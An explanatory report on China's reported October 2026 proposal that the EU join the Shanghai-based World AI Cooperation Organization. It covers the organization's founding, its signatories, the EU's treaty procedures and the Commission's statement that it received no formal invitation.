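# China's reported invitation to the EU to join the World AI Cooperation Organization

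## How China came to found a world AI organization

In October 2026 the Brussels news outlet Rapporteur reported that China had proposed that the European Union (EU) join the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. The Azerbaijani outlet Зеркало.az repeated the report in *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ* (2026). On 23 October a spokesperson for the European Commission, the EU's executive, said the EU had received no formal invitation, according to EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026).

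WAICO was then three months old. China had started in 2023 by supporting talks inside the United Nations, and less than three years later it had founded a treaty organization outside the UN.

### From the UN framework to Shanghai

Xi Jinping, China's president, announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the third Belt and Road Forum, a summit for partners in China's overseas infrastructure programme. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) grouped it with three broader Chinese programmes on development, security and civilization.

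China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published two days after Xi's speech, makes eleven recommendations. Most would raise few objections, such as that AI should stay under human control and that governments should test systems according to their level of risk. Others are more pointed. Suppliers of AI should respect the sovereignty of the countries they sell to, and China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to keep others from developing the technology. That wording names no country, but it fits American export controls on advanced chips, which Washington had tightened the day before Xi spoke.

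In the Initiative, China supported discussions "within the United Nations framework" about an international institution to govern AI, but it did not yet propose a host, a membership or a programme of work. Its permanent representative in New York sent the text to the UN Secretary-General on 23 October (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023).

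China kept working through the UN during 2024. *外交部：欢迎更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, a China News Service report by 李 and 谢 (2026), gives a foreign ministry spokesperson's later list of the results. The General Assembly passed by consensus a resolution China had promoted on cooperation in AI capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries acquire the skills and infrastructure to use AI. China also set up a group of like-minded countries on the subject and published an action plan. Capacity-building remained central to China's offer when it turned to founding an organization.

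On 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranking leader, opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a proposal for a world AI cooperation organization. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported Li's argument that global AI governance appeared fragmented, so countries needed to coordinate on a framework and rules with broad consensus. Bloomberg's *China Premier Warns of AI ‘Monopoly’ as US Effort Quickens* (2025) gave more weight to his warning that AI could become exclusive to a few nations or companies, none of which he named.

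A new organization reduces fragmentation in AI governance only if the countries that matter join it; otherwise it adds another competing framework. Chinese officials seem to have had a gradual process in mind. According to Xinhua's *Chinese government proposes creation of global AI cooperation organization* (2025), sources close to the matter told the state news agency a day after the speech that the organization would help members align their development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and so form a global framework over time, with "full respect for the differences in policies and practices among countries". These aims are in tension, because aligning rules requires some members to change theirs. The EU already has a binding AI law, the AI Act, so it would have more to change than a country without one.

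The same sources described the project as a response to calls from the "Global South" (the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) for help in closing the gap in AI. They said China was considering Shanghai for the headquarters and was ready to discuss arrangements with any country willing to join.

Xi took up the proposal on 1 November 2025 in Gyeongju, South Korea, at the summit of APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific Rim economies that includes the United States but no EU members. In the full text of the speech, *Jointly Forging a Sustainable and Brighter Future* (2025), Xi hoped that the organization would supply "public goods on AI" through cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technological standards. The Chinese foreign ministry's shorter account, *President Xi Jinping Continues to Attend the 32nd APEC Economic Leaders’ Meeting* (2025), mentions the public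 goods but not the rules and standards. The German broadcaster DW also reported the proposal briefly in its summit coverage. According to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), this speech was the first time that China's top leader had formally put the plan to a multilateral summit of leaders.

By the following summer the preparations were nearly complete. At a press conference in Beijing on 17 June 2026 for a white paper on global governance, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that China was speeding up the work and welcomed all parties to join in promoting AI for good (Zhao, 2026, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*). "All parties" is broad enough to include the EU, but the welcome was addressed to no one in particular and set no terms. If a Chinese official repeated it to a Commission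 counterpart in the autumn, that would have been an offer of sorts, but the Commission would not have had to call it a formal invitation. At the same press conference, Zhou Haibing, deputy head of China's main economic planning agency, said that China supported the UN as the main channel for governing AI.

A month later, on 16 July 2026, Wang Yi signed the organization's founding agreement for China, the day before the 2026 World AI Conference opened in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) reports 29 signatories. Ministers or senior officials from Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia were among those who signed, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. The ministry says the agreement describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

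WAICO is not part of the UN, despite the reference to the Charter and Guterres's presence, and Caixin Global (2026) described it as operating outside the UN system. The next day, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry how WAICO related to the UN's own platforms on AI. Spokesperson Lin Jian replied that China had always favoured governing AI within the UN framework, according to 新华网's *外交部：将推动世界人工智能合作组织尽早启动运转* (2026). Lin cited the capacity-building resolution and China's support for the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation, but described no institutional link between WAICO and the UN. The lack of such a link is a reason for caution for a government that wants AI rules to come from the UN. China can reply that the 2023 Initiative supported talks on a UN institution without ruling out other bodies in the meantime.

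Just under a year passed between Li's proposal and the signing. In that time, China's public case for the organization focused heavily on developing countries and hardly mentioned Europe. When Xi opened the Shanghai conference on 17 July, he named the groupings with which China would expand AI cooperation. According to Ng and Chan (2026), in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* for the Associated Press, the list included the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the African Union, the League of Arab States, the Latin American and Caribbean states, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization and the BRICS group of emerging economies, but not the EU.

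### The rivalry with the United States

China built WAICO during a contest with the United States over who makes the most capable AI and whose technology other countries adopt. American-led restrictions have cut China off from some of the most advanced technologies, and Xi objected in the Shanghai speech to "overstretching" national security in AI. The United States leads Pax Silica, a coalition on supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals that it launched in December 2025. The EU signed the coalition's declaration in June 2026. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng and Chan that WAICO can be viewed as China's answer to Pax Silica. Li proposed WAICO more than four months before Pax Silica began, so the coalition cannot have prompted the idea, though it may help explain why China moved so fast in 2026. If anything prompted the proposal, a better candidate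 is the AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, three days before Li spoke, and which called for exporting American AI systems to allies. The two governments are still in contact, and after President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI development and governance.

### Who acts for the EU

The EU is a union of 27 member states with common institutions, and the institution that receives a proposal from abroad is usually not the one that decides on it. News reports often call both "the EU" or "Brussels".

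The European Commission proposes EU laws, checks that member states apply them, and speaks for the EU abroad on most subjects. The main exception is foreign and security policy, where the High Representative, whose post is similar to a foreign minister's, speaks for the EU. The Commission negotiates most of the EU's treaties but cannot bring the EU into one on its own.

That power lies with the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the 27 governments meet. The Council authorizes the Commission to open treaty negotiations, and after the talks it decides whether the EU signs the treaty and whether the EU becomes bound by it. The European Council, where presidents and prime ministers meet, is a separate institution that sets the EU's general direction and does not conclude treaties. The European Parliament, which EU citizens elect directly, cannot start the process or rewrite the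 text, but it can block many kinds of treaty by refusing consent.

The member states also have their own foreign ministries and their own seats in international organizations. France or Hungary could in principle consider joining WAICO without waiting for the EU, although EU law limits what member states may agree to alone in fields where the EU has taken over the power to act. China could therefore approach the EU as a whole or individual member states, and a proposal to the Commission does only the first.

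### Joining by treaty and signing a declaration

A treaty creates obligations under international law, and governments usually enter one in stages. They negotiate a text and then sign it. Signing normally shows that a state intends to ratify the treaty, and in the meantime the state must not defeat the treaty's purpose. The state is bound once it has ratified, often after a vote in its parliament, and the treaty has come into force. The treaty sets out when it comes into force, commonly after a set number of ratifications.

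In WAICO's case, China signed in July, but its legislature's standing committee did not approve ratification until the autumn. On 9 November the foreign ministry said that China had been the first to ratify, according to a Xinhua report, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026), which gave a count of 38 founding members by then. Between July and the autumn, WAICO therefore had dozens of signatories, but none had completed ratification.

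Joining an international organization means accepting its founding treaty. Some treaties let the organization bind its members by majority vote, while others require little beyond a budget contribution and attendance at meetings. The treaty also determines who may join. Many admit only states, while others contain a regional organization clause, which lets a body such as the EU become a member too. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization had to amend its constitution in 1991 before it could admit the European Community, the EU's predecessor. In statements on 26 October and 9 November 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry welcomed "more countries" into WAICO. The EU is not a country, but press statements like these are too loosely worded to establish whether it could legally join.

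A political declaration, by contrast, is a statement of shared aims that governments sign but do not ratify. A signatory can later withdraw without breaking the law, though it may annoy its partners. The EU regularly joins such declarations. The Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration on the EU's behalf on 25 June 2026. In September it joined the leaders of 21 countries in calling for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The procedure is lighter, but the Commission still may not commit the EU to a policy that the Council has not endorsed.

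The EU's signature on the Pax Silica declaration is therefore poor evidence of how quickly or readily it could join WAICO. Signing the declaration required agreement on a statement of aims, while joining WAICO would require a treaty open to the EU, a decision by the Council and probably a vote in the Parliament. Even though the declaration is not legally binding, having signed it with the United States can still make a government hesitate to join an organization that China founded.

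## What was reported in October 2026 and what the Commission said

Almost everything public about the Chinese offer comes from two short articles. Зеркало.az summarized the Rapporteur story in Russian on 23 October 2026, and EconoTimes included the Commission's position in a round-up of EU technology policy on 29 October. The Rapporteur story itself is available second-hand, and a summary in another language can easily lose the original's qualifications.

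### Rapporteur's claims

Rapporteur's main claim was that China had proposed to the Commission that it join WAICO. The outlet cited unnamed sources, and it is unclear from the summary whether they worked for the Commission, a member state or the Chinese government. Their motives would differ depending on whom they worked for. A Chinese official might want to show that WAICO appeals to more than developing countries, while an official from a member state might want to press the Commission to explain what it was discussing with Beijing.

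The summary also omits who made the proposal, who received it, when, and whether it was in writing, which makes it hard to judge how serious the proposal was. China may have meant full membership or something looser, such as observer status. Read literally, the Russian sentence means that the Commission would join, not the EU, but this is probably a journalist's loose wording. Зеркало.az wrote that China "proposed" membership, which is weaker than "invited", but it was paraphrasing a foreign-language story, and Rapporteur may have used a different word.

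Rapporteur also reported that the Commission had told national experts about the proposal in the week of Monday 19 October. In Brussels, "national experts" usually means officials whom member states send to technical meetings. Зеркало.az does not identify the meeting, which could have been of one of the Council's working groups or of the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where member states coordinate on the AI Act.

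The reported briefing is the most useful part of the story because it is the easiest to check. A briefing for officials from up to 27 governments has dozens of witnesses, far more than a remark between two diplomats, and someone probably took minutes. If the briefing happened, the Commission thought the proposal was worth passing on, but did not necessarily favour it. The Council would have to decide on membership, so the Commission had good reason to tell governments about the proposal even if it expected to turn it down. Nothing in the summary suggests that the Commission asked for permission to negotiate.

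The story's last claim was that 28 countries had joined WAICO, none of them from the EU, but this figure was out of date. China was one of the 29 countries that signed on 16 July, so 28 is the number that signed alongside it. More signed on 31 July, when representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Viet Nam met a Chinese assistant foreign minister in Beijing, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* that the total had reached 38 by 19 August. Excluding China, the correct figure in October would have been 37. "Joined" also overstates the status of countries that had signed the agreement but not ratified it.

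This error probably shouldn't count much against the rest of the story. Reporters with a tip from a source often take the background from older coverage, and 28 looks like a number from coverage of the July ceremony. It would be more worrying if the number came from the source. An official who had recently read a Chinese proposal, or a Commission note about one, would presumably have seen a newer count, so a source who gave 28 may not have been closely involved. The claim that no EU country had joined is better supported, since the Chinese government named no EU countries in its accounts of the two ceremonies.

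Зеркало.az repeated Rapporteur's story about the offer and added no reporting of its own. Its article is evidence that Rapporteur published the story, but repetition by Зеркало.az or any other outlet does not make the story more likely to be true.

### Regnier's statement

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 23 October that the EU had received no formal invitation, according to a paraphrase in EconoTimes. The article does not quote Regnier, describe the setting, give the question or mention Rapporteur. Journalists had probably asked him about Rapporteur's story, but this is inferred from the date.

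A reader of the paraphrase cannot tell whether Regnier used the word "formal", which matters to how far the statement supports Rapporteur's story. "We have received no formal invitation, but there have been contacts" would confirm much of the story, while "Nobody has invited us", which a journalist might later paraphrase as "no formal invitation", would come close to denying it. Commission spokespeople take questions at a midday briefing in Brussels on working days, and the Commission records it, so a recording should exist if Regnier spoke there.

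If the paraphrase is accurate, the statement does not rule out an informal proposal. EconoTimes does not report Regnier denying either that China had raised the subject of membership or that the Commission had briefed national experts. But Regnier was speaking about the whole EU, so a formal invitation to the European External Action Service, a diplomatic service separate from the Commission, or to the EU's delegation in Beijing would also contradict the statement.

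Rapporteur and Regnier can therefore both be right if China made a proposal that the Commission did not regard as a formal invitation. Governments often ask in private whether an invitation would be welcome before they issue it, because a public refusal embarrasses both sides. The Commission had its own reason to keep the matter informal. It had signed the Pax Silica declaration with the United States four months earlier. A formal invitation from China would have forced the EU to accept, refuse or visibly delay, and Regnier avoided all three by denying only that China had made a formal invitation.

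One of the accounts may also be wrong. Rapporteur's sources may have described a polite remark as a proposal, or Regnier may not have known about a document elsewhere in the institutions. The statement covers only the period up to 23 October, so China could have sent a formal invitation afterwards, although there is no sign that it did.

### How China might have made the approach

Nobody has publicly said what form the approach took, so any account of it is an interpretation of thin evidence. The main possibilities are an exploratory conversation, a letter between officials, a diplomatic note to the EU, and a general call to join that someone took as an offer.

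In an oral sounding, a Chinese diplomat would have asked a Commission official whether the EU might be interested in WAICO. This fits Regnier's statement easily but Rapporteur's story a little less well, because the Commission would not normally brief national governments about a passing remark. It might do so if a senior person had asked, or if it wanted to know the member states' reactions before replying.

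Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi visited two EU members, Croatia and Bulgaria, during a trip from 14 to 20 October. On 20 October, Xinhua asked what message the trip was meant to send to Europe at a time of trade friction. Spokesperson Mao Ning replied that China's foreign policy favoured partnership and dialogue over alliances, and that trade disputes should not affect the wider relationship with the EU, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on October 20, 2026* (2026).

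The trip shows little more than that China wanted better relations with Europe when the story appeared. An offer of a seat in WAICO would fit that message, and the trip ended in the same week as the reported briefing of national experts. But Mao did not mention AI in that answer, and the hosts in Zagreb and Sofia were national governments, whereas Rapporteur described a proposal to the Commission.

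La Lettre's *Chinese diplomacy reaching out to MEPs across political board* (2026), published on 5 October, reports that Chinese diplomats in Strasbourg had also been approaching members of the European Parliament from across the political spectrum and had offered some of them all-expenses-paid trips to Beijing. La Lettre took this as a sign of a thaw between China and the Parliament, but it also reported that France had stepped up its counter-intelligence work in the city. These contacts make an informal approach to the Commission more plausible, but they are not evidence that one took place.

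A letter between officials would explain the briefing better. A Chinese ministry, or China's mission to the EU in Brussels, might have written to a Commission department describing WAICO and suggesting that the EU take part. The Commission could then have passed the contents on to national experts as a routine matter. It could still have said there was no formal invitation if the letter's sender lacked the authority to issue one, or if the letter raised membership only as a subject for discussion. But neither published account mentions a letter, which weakens this explanation.

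A diplomatic note is much harder to reconcile with Regnier's statement. Governments and embassies use these notes for official business, so one that asked the EU to join WAICO would be a formal invitation in any ordinary sense. The Commission could hardly have received such a note by 23 October and then denied it. But if the EU's delegation only received a copy of a note sent to every embassy in Beijing to announce that the agreement was open for signature, the Commission could reasonably say that nobody had invited the EU in particular.

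This last case comes close to a general call. China had made several, beginning in June with Wang Yi's welcome to "all parties", which Zhao reported. A general call would make Regnier's statement straightforwardly true, but it would also mean that Rapporteur's sources had badly misunderstood what they heard. The Commission would have had no reason to brief national experts in the third week of October about a welcome that had been public for four months. Accepting this reading therefore means discounting the most specific claim in the story.

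An exploratory conversation or a letter between officials therefore fits best, because either would be largely consistent with both published accounts. There is too little evidence to tell which of the two it was. A formal note to the EU is the least likely of the four possibilities.

### Comments after 23 October

After the story appeared, the Chinese foreign ministry welcomed "more countries" into WAICO but did not mention the EU. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun said this on 26 October at the end of a long answer to the state broadcaster CCTV about AI capacity-building, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on October 26, 2026* (2026). The government had just published a progress report on that subject.

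Guo's answer was probably not a reply to Regnier, although it came one working day later. The question had nothing to do with Europe, and most of the answer was about developing countries' representation in global governance and their right to develop AI independently. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's original transcript, *2026年10月26日外交部发言人郭嘉昆主持例行记者会* (2026), uses 国家, the ordinary Chinese word for a state or country, so the English version did not narrow a broader term that might have included the EU.

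Guo repeated the welcome on 9 November, this time in reply to a question about China's ratification of the founding agreement. 曹 and 孙 report that Guo promised the organization would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) described the organization's purpose in the same way the next day. If China wanted the EU to join, it had not changed its public case for WAICO to attract the EU.

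The ministry's silence about the EU is weak evidence either way about whether China approached the Commission. China would not want to discuss a private approach at a press conference, and if it had made none, it would still have had little reason to deny the story, since a report that Europe might join is good publicity for a new organization.

By early December 2026, no comment on the story was known from China's mission to the EU, any member state's government or any member of the European Parliament. A minister's answer in a national parliament, or a post by a single member of the European Parliament, could easily have been missed in other countries. But if the Commission did brief national experts, officials in several capitals have known since October whether Rapporteur was right, and none is known to have confirmed or denied the story on the record.

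Any member of the European Parliament could seek a firmer answer by submitting a written question, to which the Commission normally has six weeks to reply. A question about whether China had raised membership "in any form" would be harder to answer by just denying a formal invitation. EU citizens and residents can also request the papers from the reported briefing under the EU's rules on access to documents, but the Commission may refuse if publication would harm the EU's international relations.

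## What members of the organization sign up to

A country that joins WAICO accepts its founding agreement, most of which outsiders know only through summaries. Chinese officials have described WAICO's aims and legal status but have said far less about who decides, who pays and who may join. The EU would need to know all three before it could judge an offer of membership.

### Whether the agreement is public

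According to *WAICO emerges* (Hárs, 2026), the text was not yet public on 18 July, two days after the signing ceremony. Hárs, who teaches international law at a university in Budapest, assumed that China had sent it to the states it invited to join in the first round, but wrote that everyone else knew very little about the admission criteria, structure or budget. China was more open about the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), a Chinese-led development bank, whose articles were public when 50 countries signed them in June 2015.

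Since July, two governments have taken steps that often lead to a treaty's publication. The standing committee of China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). The committee's published decision is one sentence long and contains no reservations or treaty text. Chinese law requires the committee's official gazette to print treaties the committee ratifies, so the Chinese version should appear there if it has not already.

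Russia may have published a draft much earlier. Парламентская газета, the Russian parliament's newspaper, reported that a government order approving Russia's signature appeared on the official legal portal on 17 July. Such orders approve a draft treaty and often attach it. In November the government accepted the agreement by decree. *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (Казаков, 2026) quotes only the decree's operative sentence.

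A full text may therefore exist in an official journal in Chinese or Russian, but none seems to have reached a wider audience. China could also send the Commission a copy directly. Knowing whether it did so in October would make it much easier to judge how serious the approach was, because the Commission could hardly assess membership of an organization whose rules it had not seen.

The table shows what is known about each point. "Text" means that the Chinese foreign ministry or Xinhua attributes the point to the agreement itself.

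| Point | What is known | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Independent intergovernmental organization | Text |
| Aims | International cooperation and global governance on AI, so that it develops in a beneficial, safe and fair way | Text |
| Headquarters | Shanghai | Text |
| Priorities | Capacity-building, matching supply with demand, support for the UN's role | Unnamed sources quoted by Xinhua |
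| Organs | The agreement sets out a structure | Details unknown |
| Voting | The agreement sets out a decision procedure | Details unknown |
| Budget | Nothing | Unknown |
| Ratification | China has ratified and Russia has accepted | Officials |
| Entry into force | Nothing on the number of ratifications needed | Unknown |
| Admission | China welcomes "more countries" | Officials; criteria unknown |
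| Regional organization clause | Nothing | Unknown |
| Observers | Nothing | Unknown |

### Legal status and decision-making

An independent intergovernmental organization normally has its own legal personality, so it can hire staff, own property and sign contracts. Its members can be outvoted or sued only as far as its treaty allows. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) also reports that the agreement includes a commitment to the purposes of the UN Charter. That commitment gives the UN no say in WAICO's work. Hárs noted that Guterres called for stricter regulation of AI in Shanghai but did not explicitly endorse WAICO.

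The best account of the agreement's contents is *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* by 孙 and 周 (2026), a Xinhua report published three days after the signing. Its unnamed sources said that the agreement covers WAICO's purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision procedures and membership. So the signatories have already agreed on rules for these matters, and the table has gaps because China has chosen not to disclose some of them.

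The same sources said that members would follow the principles of sovereign equality, mutual respect, and consulting and building together. Sovereign equality suggests one vote for each member, though the sources did not describe the voting rules. At the AIIB, by contrast, votes depend largely on each member's capital, and China holds about a quarter of them, enough to block the most important decisions. Even with equal votes, WAICO could decide by consensus or by majority. Consensus would let any member block a decision, while majority voting would give the EU one vote out of nearly forty, most of them held by developing countries with close ties to China.

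How much this matters depends on whether WAICO's decisions bind its members. Under Russia's 1995 law on treaties, parliament must ratify an agreement to join an international organization if the agreement hands over some of the state's powers or makes the organization's decisions legally binding on Russia. The government accepted the WAICO agreement without parliamentary ratification, in a decree signed by Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin, so it seems to have concluded that the agreement does neither. It may have misread the agreement or chosen a convenient reading, but it had the text and a legal reason to check this point.

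孙 and 周's sources similarly called WAICO a platform for exchange and cooperation, and said that membership would not affect a country's cooperation with third parties or place "unnecessary" limits on its AI development. The assurance about third parties was presumably meant for governments that also work with the United States. It would reassure the EU more if it came from an article of the agreement. The word "unnecessary" also leaves room for limits that WAICO considers necessary.

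Nothing is known about the budget. Host countries often provide the building and pay some of the early costs, while members contribute according to a scale. If China paid for most of WAICO, joining would be cheap, but China would have more influence over the staff and the programme of work than its single vote would give it. If contributions were based on national income, joining would be expensive for the EU, because its economy is far larger than that of any signatory except China.

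### Ratification and entry into force

Russia's foreign ministry has to notify the Chinese government of the acceptance, according to Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026). This suggests China is the depositary, the government that keeps the original treaty and records who has joined. Acceptance has the same legal effect as ratification, and many treaties allow a state to use whichever its own law provides for. So at least two countries had taken the final step by late November, although more may have done so without attracting attention abroad.

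Two may or may not be enough. The AIIB's articles, for example, required ten, from countries holding at least half of the bank's initial capital, and came into force in December 2015, six months after the signing. 曹 and 孙 reported that on 9 November a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson still described WAICO as being set up and promised to bring it into operation. Any invitation to the EU in October would therefore have been to join an organization that was not yet operating.

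Joining early can have advantages. The first members usually choose the head of the secretariat, adopt the rules of procedure and agree on the first budget. China also gives early signatories the title of founding member, including countries that signed two weeks after the ceremony. It is unclear whether the title brings any rights or when the offer ends. To take part in these early decisions, the EU would have to move much faster than it usually does on treaties.

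### Admission, regional bodies and observers

According to Hárs, WAICO's founders advertise it as open to every state that accepts the principles of its founding document, which Hárs had not seen. Hárs also thought the emphasis on the Global South might put off countries that felt the organization was not for them.

The EU itself could join only if the treaty lets regional organizations become members, and there is no direct evidence on whether it does. The circumstantial evidence slightly suggests that it does not. China counts only countries among the founding members. Neither the African Union nor the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is known to have signed, although Xi named both in Shanghai as partners for Chinese cooperation on AI. 孙 and 周's sources said that WAICO would explore cooperation with the UN and other "international and regional organizations", which treats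 such bodies as outside partners. But a treaty can be open to regional organizations for years before any of them joins, and a regional organization may first need a mandate from its members.

If there is no such clause, the EU could join only after the members amended the agreement, as the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization amended its constitution to admit the European Community. An offer of full membership would then have been premature. China may have had something short of that in mind, or it may have wanted to find out whether the EU was interested before asking the other signatories for an amendment.

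Observer status would be the most obvious option short of membership. Observers normally attend meetings, receive documents and may speak if the chair allows, but they do not vote or pay the regular contribution. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported that representatives of other countries and of international organizations attended the signing ceremony, but their attendance does not show whether the agreement provides for observers.

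### Who has signed

China's English-language announcements do not include a full list of signatories. The ministry's account of the ceremony named Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia besides China. The RCC, an intergovernmental body for communications in former Soviet countries, listed six of its members among the founders in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026): Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, and Hárs adds Nicaragua, South Africa, Ethiopia and Kenya.

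Ten of the 29 founding countries are African and 12 are Asian, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Of the other seven, four are Latin American and three are European.

Eight more countries signed at the end of July. The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV reported that Dominica's ambassador signed on 30 July, and that Georgia, Tanzania, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Viet Nam signed on 31 July. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) gives an English account of that day. The eight signatures brought the total to 37, one fewer than the foreign ministry's latest count of 38.

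| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 10, including Ethiopia, Kenya and South Africa | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo | 13 |
| Asia | 12, including China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Pakistan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Viet Nam | 15 |
| Europe | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia | 4 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica | 5 |
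| Not identified | | | 1 |
| All | 29 | 8 | 38 |

Georgia could equally count as Asian. The table puts it in Europe because it belongs to the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organization.

Some published accounts of the membership are wrong. Hárs wrote on 18 July that every ASEAN member except Thailand, Singapore and the Philippines had joined, but Brunei and Viet Nam did not sign until two weeks later. Without those two, Hárs's description leaves Cambodia, Malaysia, Myanmar and Timor-Leste, which may be the four Asian members that the table leaves unnamed, though a full official list could show otherwise. Hárs also dated the ceremony to 17 July and described the signatories as heads of state and government, but the ministry's account gives 16 July and names ministers and officials.

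No EU member state and no member of the G7 group of rich democracies was among the founders. None of the eight countries that signed at the end of July belongs to either group, and if an EU or G7 member had become the 38th signatory, it would very likely have made headlines. South Korea, Australia and New Zealand are also missing from Hárs's account.

Serbia and Georgia, which have both signed, are candidates for EU membership. Hárs was not surprised that Serbia signed, given the large Chinese investments there. WAICO therefore already includes countries that have promised to adopt EU law, including the AI Act, if they join the Union. Kazakhstan has also joined Pax Silica, the American project, which shows that a government can take part in both.

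India is the most important non-Western country missing from the organization. It was the only one of the five BRICS members from before the group's recent expansion that did not sign. Hárs attributes this to India's hostility to Pakistan, a founding member with Chinese weapons, and to India's habit of using EU law as a model for its own. The first reason seems stronger to me, since Brazil has also drawn on European models and still signed.

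Africa's turnout was also modest, with ten of its 55 countries signing in the first round and three more since. Hárs found ten surprisingly few given China's influence there, and thought that Ethiopia and Kenya had little choice because of their infrastructure debts to China. Debt cannot fully explain which countries signed, because many more than 13 African countries have borrowed heavily from China.

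A much larger group attended the conference itself, with official representatives from 102 countries and international organizations, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Many governments therefore sent someone to Shanghai but have not signed, at least so far.

### What China has pledged

China attached three practical offers to the project at the July conference: 5,000 training places over five years, AI application centres that it would set up with regional bodies, and a weather-warning system. These are best understood as pledges by China rather than by WAICO, which had no staff or known budget in July. China was still setting WAICO up in November, so Chinese agencies must have run anything that began before then. 孙 and 周 don't mention any of the three by name in their account of WAICO's priorities.

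The training places come closest to WAICO's own work, because 孙 and 周's sources listed staff training as a method of capacity-building. China could easily hand the programme to WAICO later. The programme is not large, since each of the other 37 signatories would get only about 27 places a year even if China reserved every place for them, and there is no indication that it will.

The centres fit WAICO less well, since their partners are regional bodies and most of those bodies' members have not joined WAICO. A centre with the African Union, for example, would serve 55 countries, only 13 of which have signed the founding agreement. Countries can apparently benefit from the centres without joining WAICO.

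The weather-warning system may be older than WAICO. At the 2025 conference where Li Qiang first proposed the organization, China's meteorological service presented MAZU, an AI early-warning system for use abroad. If the 2026 pledge extends MAZU, China has attached an existing project to a new institution. It is unclear how far any of the three pledges has been carried out.

None of this offers much to the EU, which has its own universities, weather services and development budget. The EU could contribute money or expertise to such projects without becoming a member.

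### Setting norms or delivering aid

Experts disagree about what WAICO is for. Hárs expects it to set norms and describes it as the first international organization created to regulate AI and harmonize how states behave. In Hárs's view, China founded WAICO because governments were too far apart to agree on a UN body soon, and because a new organization would be easier to shape than an old one. Hárs compares it with the AIIB and the New Development Bank, which China helped to create when Western governments would not give up their leading positions in the older financial institutions.

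The other reading is that WAICO groups the aid China already gives country by country under a common name, with a secretariat in Shanghai. Training courses, equipment and joint projects would continue much as before. Members could ask for help in one place, and China would get credit for setting up a multilateral organization.

Most of what officials have said since July supports the second reading. The first priority that 孙 and 周 report is capacity-building, followed by a platform to match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, along with "AI+" projects, a term from China's policy of spreading AI through its economy. Since China is by far the largest supplier of AI among the signatories, the platform would also help Chinese companies find customers. Xi presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Botswana Daily News' *Mankind creates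 first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

The main evidence for norm-setting concerns technical standards. The RCC lists harmonizing them as one of WAICO's main functions, along with making AI systems interoperable and supporting open-source software. It does not say where the list comes from, but six of its members signed the agreement and would have had the text. Chinese officials also spoke of aligning standards when they first proposed the organization in 2025, but have said less about this since the signing.

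WAICO could influence standards without the power to impose them. The technical recommendations of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, are voluntary, but many developing countries adopt them because they lack the staff to write their own. If WAICO recommended a way to test or label AI systems, and China trained officials to use it and supplied systems that complied, members might adopt it without being legally required to. WAICO would then be setting norms by delivering aid, and the two readings would differ less than they appear to.

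This route would work better for everyday uses of AI than for the most advanced models. Among the signatories, only China has companies that train models near the frontier, so a WAICO rule on such models would mostly regulate Chinese companies, which Beijing can do without a treaty. The rule would not cover American companies, or European ones unless the EU joined.

The agreement's articles on structure would help settle which view is right. A permanent committee with authority to adopt standards would be strong evidence for Hárs's view, while a project fund and a training department without such a committee would favour the other.

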